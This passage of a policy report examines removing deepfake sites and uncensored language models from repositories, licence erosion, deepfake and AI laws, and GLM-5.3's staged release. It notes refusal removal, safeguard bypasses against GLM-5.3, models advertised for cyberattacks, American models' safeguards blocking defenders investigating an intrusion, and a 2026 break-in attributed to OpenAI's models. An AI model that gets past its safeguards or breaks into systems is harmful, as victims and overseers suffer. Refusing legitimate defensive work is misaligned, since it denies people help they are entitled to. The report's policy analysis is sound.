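Earlier closures had similar results. MrDeepfakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum in 2018. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite research on an American law against sex trafficking passed the same year. Two large sites for sex advertisements closed after it passed, but advertisements increased again within months, and more people visited foreign sites. However, some of the studies they cite found that bans reduced activity and abusive language on the site that imposed them.

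In September 2026, New York prosecutors seized 12 deepfake websites. The sites carried sexual images of 1,200 people, according to *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (Cole, 2026). This newer case may offer a better test, but nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of what users did next.

### Removals of altered language models

There is less evidence about uncensored language models, partly because Hugging Face allows most of them. After 10a Labs finished collecting data for its census in March 2026, the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face. The account had published 936 compressed copies of uncensored models, or 11% of those in the census.

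10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face removed the account or its owner deleted it. The company writes that copies of the account's files remain elsewhere, but does not say how many. The claim is plausible because other redistributors work from the same originals. Anyone could check it by searching for other compressed copies of each of the 936 named models and seeing whether downloads of those copies rose after the account disappeared.

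In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. The following month, Stokel-Walker found that the same person still offered another altered GLM-5.3, which users could download after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts also advertised models for attacks, including one whose makers claimed it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

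Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without safeguards can do both, but its maker may not have designed it to, so moderators have to judge its purpose from what the maker writes. The removed model was named for its purpose. If Hugging Face acts mainly on names and descriptions, makers can avoid removal by choosing blander ones, as the people who re-uploaded Civitai's models did. That would make the models somewhat harder for buyers and novices to find, and harder for researchers to count.

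Hugging Face has removed models inconsistently before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that the company removed several models that imitated the Chinese president singing, one of them on the grounds that it did so without his consent. It left up similar models of Joe Biden.

### Why one copy usually survives

Suppose a repository tries to remove every copy of a model and succeeds with each copy 90% of the time, independently of the others. With *n* copies, the chance that at least one survives is

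1 − 0.9ⁿ

If each copy of a model independently has a 90% chance of being removed, the chance that at least one survives is 27% for three copies (1 − 0.9³) and 65% for ten. Judging by the 10a Labs census, three copies is about average for an uncensored model, and ten is realistic for a popular one. The 90% figure is made up for illustration, and the removals that journalists have followed on Hugging Face suggest that the real rate is lower.

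The chances are not really independent, however, because a few redistributors hold many of the copies. If eight of the ten copies belong to one account and the repository either removes the whole account or leaves it alone, only three separate decisions matter. The chance of survival then falls back to 27%:

| How the copies are held | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors |
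|---|---|---|
| 3 copies, separate accounts | 27% | 0.3 |
| 10 copies, separate accounts | 65% | 1 |
| 10 copies, eight in one account | 27% | 1 |
| 10 copies, all in one account | 10% | 1 |

The last three rows have the same average number of surviving copies. When copies are grouped together, complete removal is more likely, but a failed removal leaves many copies online. This is roughly what happened with the re-uploaded Civitai models, where Hugging Face removed individual files but left the main uploaders' accounts open.

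10a Labs argues that because the few largest redistributors held about half the compressed copies in its census, acting against them would affect more copies than acting against producers. This is sound for the number of files online on a given day, but nobody has tested whether the effect would last. Compressing a model is quick and the software is free, so others can compress it again as long as the original stays online. Closing a redistributor's account can also remove many harmless models, because some redistributors compress models of every kind.

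The calculation covers only copies that a repository can reach. Anyone who kept a copy can upload it again, so erasing a model that people have downloaded hundreds of times is practically impossible. The repository can still remove the copies that are easy to find, but it has to keep doing so.

### Stopping new uploads

Cui and colleagues conclude that repositories should concentrate on keeping harmful models from being published. A repository can easily detect exact copies of models that a site has already deleted by calculating a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, for every upload and comparing it with the hashes of the deleted files. Civitai used hashes to identify its models, and Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included those hashes, so Hugging Face could have found many exact copies whatever their names were. But changing even one number in a file produces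 a completely different hash, so an uploader can get past the check by compressing a model, merging it with another or training it a little further.

Hash matching can't catch a new model, because there is no earlier hash to match. Civitai can recognise a film star's name or face, but Maiberg points out that automated systems can't tell when a model depicts a private person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that repositories require uploaders to state whether the person in a model consented, and to provide evidence before the model goes online. When Civitai announced the ban, it said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might let it bring back models of people who had agreed.

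Cutting off money could also discourage new models. When Civitai's card payments stopped, users lost the usual way to buy the currency they had used to reward people for making models. But Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency, and many people on 4chan make deepfakes for strangers for free.

It is unknown whether the ban slowed the making of new adapters, because nobody has published a count that covers all the sites where people might have posted them. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words often associated with abusive image and video models and got more than 29,000 results, most of them on Civitai. Their search terms included ordinary words such as "realistic", so the total is a poor measure of how many of the models were abusive or how many were new.

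NPR reports that in May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 language models uncensored by one popular method of editing weights, up from about 600 in 2024. Hugging Face removed few of them during that time, so the growth shows how fast such models multiply when a repository mostly leaves them alone, but not what a consistently enforced ban would do.

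## Licences, laws and release decisions

Deleting files removes copies from one repository at a time, but developers, repositories and governments have also made rules for everyone who publishes, alters or uses a model. Licences have had little visible effect, because people often drop the terms when they build on a model, and no developer seems to have gone to court over an uncensored derivative. Most laws against sexual deepfakes punish people for making or publishing images and do not restrict the model itself. A developer's decision about whether and how to publish is the only one of these controls that takes effect before other people have the weights.

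| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it acts | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence with use restrictions | Anyone who downloads, alters or passes on the model | From download onwards | Applications rarely keep the terms |
| Repository's content policy | People who upload to that site | At upload, and while the file is online | Uneven removals |
| US Take It Down Act | People who publish images, and sites that host them | After publication | No fall in activity on three forums before the removal duty began |
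| UK offence of creating intimate images | Anyone who makes or requests one | When someone uses a model | Apparently no measurements yet |
| EU AI Act | Developers, and people who retrain a model very heavily | Around release | Few hobbyists reach the threshold |
| Australian codes and standards | Online services, including model repositories | While the service operates | Hugging Face changed its terms |
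| China's draft export controls | Exporters of listed technologies | Before export | None, because the list is not final |
| Staged or gated release | People the developer lets in early | Before general release | Meta's gate for LLaMA failed within about a week |

### What licences permit and forbid

Most popular open-weight models have licences that do not restrict what people use them for. Under a permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, anyone may use, change and redistribute the work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models have such licences. The paper explains that, under the standard definition of open source, a licence cannot prohibit use in any particular field, such as weapons research.

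Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It used the same licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights compared with 753 billion for the full GLM-5.3. The licence allows anyone to remove the refusals from either model and publish the result, as long as they include the licence notice.

Other developers list forbidden uses in their licences. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024) examines 77 clauses from seven such licences, including the one for Meta's Llama 2, and sorts them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences have clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly all the clauses simply prohibit a use. Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids sexually explicit uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Acceptable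 Use Policy* (2024) also forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so publishing an uncensored Llama 3.2 seems to break its terms.

### How the terms disappear

Licence terms can disappear when someone makes a derivative and again when a programmer builds an application on it. Laufer and colleagues studied the first step by comparing 320,065 derivatives with their parent models, and found a different licence in 15% of the pairs, or about 48,000. Most changes were from restrictive company licences to looser ones. For instance, developers who changed Gemma's licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's restrictions.

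Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness may also explain some of the changes. About 30% of derivatives have descriptions that contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", and an uploader who lets software write the description may never think about the licence. The label stayed the same in the other 85% of pairs, so most licences carry over at this first step, at least in name.

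Use restrictions in a model's licence rarely carry over to the licences of programs that use the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, searched GitHub for programs that load any of 9,112 popular models. Most use restrictions appear in licences written specifically for machine learning, but only 0.4% of the programs using models with such licences carried a licence of that kind themselves. By the researchers' rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a program broke the model's terms. In 85% of those violations, a program under a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence.

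The 35.5% rate depends heavily on the compatibility rules used. It fell to 3.2% when the researchers checked the links with a European Union table, which does not account for the special terms of machine-learning licences, and to 1.1% with a table from an earlier study. The researchers' own rule requires an application to include the model's original terms, whatever licence its own code has. But many programs only fetch a model when they run and do not contain its weights. Putting an MIT licence on such a program does not necessarily relicense the model, so 35.5% probably overstates the rate of real breaches. The 0.4% matters more for control because it suggests that people who copy a program seldom learn from its licence that the model it uses has restrictions.

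People often neglect even the simplest licence conditions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 4,077 models labelled with a permissive licence and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model did have the proper text and notice, only 5.75% of the applications built on it kept the notice. By comparison, they cite a study in which 7% to 15% of packages in three ordinary software collections had incomplete licences. Keeping a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't stop anyone from doing what they want. Since so few people do it, a clause forbidding something they want to do is unlikely to be followed more often without enforcement.

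### Why enforcement is rare

Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, of ten leading developers in 2023, all published a list of prohibited uses but only three disclosed how they enforced it. A company that hosts its model can at least close a user's account, but one that has published the weights must first find the person who broke the terms.

The developer may also have a weak legal claim. Copyright protects human authorship, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* notes that model weights may not qualify, though no court has settled the question. If they don't, a licence might still bind people who agreed to it as a contract, but it would be harder to enforce against someone who got the file from a redistributor and never agreed to it.

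The closest thing to enforcement against a derivative model came when the repository Hugging Face removed a model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. A Hugging Face co-founder said that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of separate software the model relied on, according to 404 Media. Uncensored models would be harder to challenge this way, because many descend from Qwen models that Alibaba published under Apache 2.0.

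### What Hugging Face forbids

A repository can remove a model it doesn't own, but it needs a reason. Hugging Face had no suitable rule in 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model trained on a collection of more than 130 million posts from 4chan's politics board. He had already let it post there more than 30,000 times. Gorwa and Veale (2024) report in *Moderating model marketplaces* that Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the page where visitors could try it. The staff later blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

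Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a tool and a form of content. It can reproduce text or pictures from its training data, which makes it somewhat like an illegal post, but people can also use it in ways its maker never intended. A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks the rules, but judging a model means predicting what strangers will do with it. They found that model hosts at the time fell between the laws for online platforms and the laws for AI, and were regulating themselves through licences, restricted downloads, automated checks and public discussion of their policies.

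The fuller policy Hugging Face adopted in 2023, described in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), makes consent a core value, both in what users see and in how people's identities appear. This gives moderators clear grounds to object to a model that generates sexual images of an actress. The policy is less useful against a text model that answers every request, since such a model need not depict anybody.

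The policy also prohibits all sexual content involving minors, and Hugging Face can delete content or close accounts. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, notes that another clause lets moderators act case by case on material outside the listed categories. Hugging Face could therefore remove uncensored models without changing its rules. It allows most of them, presumably because they also have lawful uses and no listed category names them.

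A newer clause makes that position harder to defend. Before uploading anything, users must "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that people could use it to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to a copy ConductAtlas captured in August 2026. Removing a model's refusals would normally increase that risk. On a strict reading, thousands of uncensored models break the rule, but the word "appropriate" lets Hugging Face decide otherwise. Who has to comply is also unclear, because ConductAtlas labels the clause as one for Australian users, while Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, says it applies to all account holders.

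Enforcement has been weak even for tools that people use on Hugging Face itself. The site lets people publish Spaces, programs that let visitors run a model through a web browser. In June 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* tested popular Spaces for editing images, and seven of the nine highly ranked ones undressed a picture of a woman on request. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the requests or the uploaded pictures.

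The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. Of those, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, or about 61% of all requests. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor. These are shares of requests, not users, so a few persistent users could have raised them. A Space is hosted, so it is much easier to control than a downloaded file.

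Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face about these findings in July (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). She wrote that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' use of safeguards, but had also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was technically impossible. She asked what the company had tried and how many tools it had removed.

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang (2026) promises in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the site will stay open to models from every developer and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's chips. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to Stan (2026) in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. As of 4 December the purchase still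 needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

The Justice Department is concerned about competition, but the same concentration affects safety, because the owner of the largest repository decides how strictly to apply its rules to millions of models. Civitai's ban on models of real people showed how quickly a large repository can act when it depends on outside companies to process payments.

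### Bans on images, tools and models

A government can ban a harmful image, a tool for making such images, or the underlying model. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, deals with images by making it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. An AI-made image counts if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real one. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child.

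Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. But the Act helps a victim only after somebody has published the image. It does not make it a crime to create an image and keep it, and it has no provisions on adapters or models.

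The law in England and Wales applies before an image is shared. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a realistic intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence came into force in February 2026. It covers a person using an offline model at home, though the police are unlikely to learn of the image unless it leaves the computer. The ban on requests may be easier to enforce, because people often post requests on public boards such as the 4chan section that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied.

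Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, also includes an offence of possessing, adapting or supplying anything made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This can include a model file. The offence covers an adapter trained for that purpose, even if the owner has not yet made an image with it, but not a general image generator. Prosecutors would have to show what the file was for, which is easier with a specialised adapter than with a model that has many uses.

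On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that undress people, AI Forensics reports. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, but national governments still had to adopt it when AI Forensics published its report in July. The report's main objection, according to The Next Web, is that a ban on apps misses the models on Hugging Face that can do the same thing. This objection is sound for people who run models themselves, but a ban on apps would still affect the many others who rely on a website or app.

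Australia regulates both the tools and the sites that distribute models. In September 2025 its regulator, eSafety, warned a British company that its three "nudify" services broke Australian rules. The services had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month from Australia, and the company then withdrew them from the country. eSafety later acted against another major nudify service. Such action stops an operator from serving one country, but it doesn't remove the model. Operators can also return under a new name. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* reports that some of the tools the organisation had asked platforms to remove soon reappeared.

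Australian law also partly fills the gap that Gorwa and Veale described. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers pornography and other age-restricted material, has a separate category for model distribution platforms. Under the rules on child abuse and terrorist material, eSafety told Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from it and used them to create child sexual exploitation material. Hugging Face then added to its terms the duty to minimise risk before uploading. If it learns that an uploader has broken the new terms, it must enforce them, or a court could impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million. This is documented evidence that a law changed a repository's rules, but not that uploaders obey them.

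### People who modify a model under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act mainly puts duties on the company that develops a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and having a policy on copyright. Developers who publish weights under a free and open licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks.

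A person who modifies a model can also take on a developer's duties, but the threshold is high. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. LLaMA's smallest version took about 82,000 GPU-hours to train, so a third would be roughly 27,000. The students who made Alpaca from it used 24 GPU-hours, and editing the weights to remove refusals can take even less.

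The Commission's threshold measures how much computing someone used, which has little to do with how dangerous the resulting model is. It spares hobbyists and small companies paperwork meant for large developers, but it also means that people who make uncensored models almost never acquire duties under this part of the Act.

None of these laws bans a language model merely because it doesn't refuse requests. A user can still break the law, for instance by using its answers to commit fraud.

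### Export controls and published weights

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

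The exemption makes sense because a licence requirement cannot bring back weights that people abroad have already downloaded. For unpublished models, the effect will depend on whether officials require a licence to upload weights to a foreign repository. If they do, they could stop a release before any copies exist. That would matter well beyond China, because Chinese models are the base for nearly half of new uncensored repositories on Hugging Face.

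The United States made a similar exception in January 2025, when the Commerce Department issued a rule that controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The next administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### Staged release and the GLM-5.3 delay

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step and can stop if something goes wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early language model. It published four versions, from smallest to largest, between February and November 2019, and watched for misuse in between. In a gated release, people can download a model only after they apply or accept conditions, but a single recipient can then pass the file on, as happened with LLaMA.

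Access restrictions work better for a hosted model, because users never receive the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws. The companies can keep this requirement in place indefinitely and cut off anyone who misuses the model.

Z.AI took this approach temporarily in August 2026. According to Axios, the company announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time, Z.AI would test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners used it in controlled environments.

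Two weeks is enough time to discover a serious fault and postpone or cancel the release. Partners could also use the model to look for flaws in their own software. Z.AI says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, although that count covers more than the two weeks. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

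The delay could not give every organisation time to install fixes, and it did not protect people outside the group of partners. It also could not make the safeguards permanent, and Z.AI acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. In later tests by Anthropic, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards most of the time, which suggests that the extra safety work did little to stop determined users. Partners' feedback may have helped fix other problems, but an outsider would need to compare the model before and after the two weeks to find out.

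### Restrict, monitor or defend

Some people want developers or governments to withhold the weights of the most capable models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing models and may have a commercial motive for the warning, but it is still true that developers can't withdraw weights after publishing them.

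*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a test of another model, Kimi K3, as evidence that the alarm may be exaggerated. In July the American and British institutes tried Kimi K3 on 41 exploit-building tasks, and it never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome. The best closed models did so in an average of 20 tasks. The result was reassuring about Kimi K3, but it soon stopped being reassuring about open-weight models in general, because by September GLM-5.3 was building complete exploits in 12% of Anthropic's attempts.

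A more lasting objection is that a government can directly restrict only developers within its reach. The strongest open-weight models come from China, so an American ban on publishing weights would leave Kimi and GLM available for download and could make American researchers and companies more dependent on them. Restrictions would work much better if the United States and China both adopted them, but China's draft controls so far extend only to licensing exports.

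A second group would leave weights open until there is evidence of serious added harm. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It concluded that the evidence at the time neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be needed. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict models that crossed one. The marginal-risk method of Kapoor and colleagues fits this approach.

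Only part of that plan survived. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) encouraged developers to publish open-weight models. CAISI tests leading models, including Chinese ones, which provides some of the evidence the NTIA wanted. But there is no public threshold at which the government would have to act. In August 2026, Axios reported that the administration seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones.

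Monitoring can show that a published model is dangerous, but by then its weights cannot be withdrawn. This problem is smaller because open models lag behind closed ones in capability, so tests of today's closed models give governments an early indication of what people will be able to download. To use that warning, a government would have to decide on its response before the open model appears and have the legal power to carry it out.

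The third position is to keep weights open and spend more on defence. Huang argues that open models strengthen cybersecurity and let universities, businesses and public institutions build on advanced AI without training everything from scratch. His company, Nvidia, sells chips used to run these models, so it benefits from their spread. Defenders who rely on hosted models can lose access to them while responding to an attack. When Hugging Face staff investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models in 2026, safeguards in American models blocked their requests, according to Axios, so they used GLM-5.2 instead.

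How well defence works depends on the harm. A software company can fix a flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update. Defence against sexual images of real people mostly means removing pictures, closing services and prosecuting those responsible, usually after someone has made the images.
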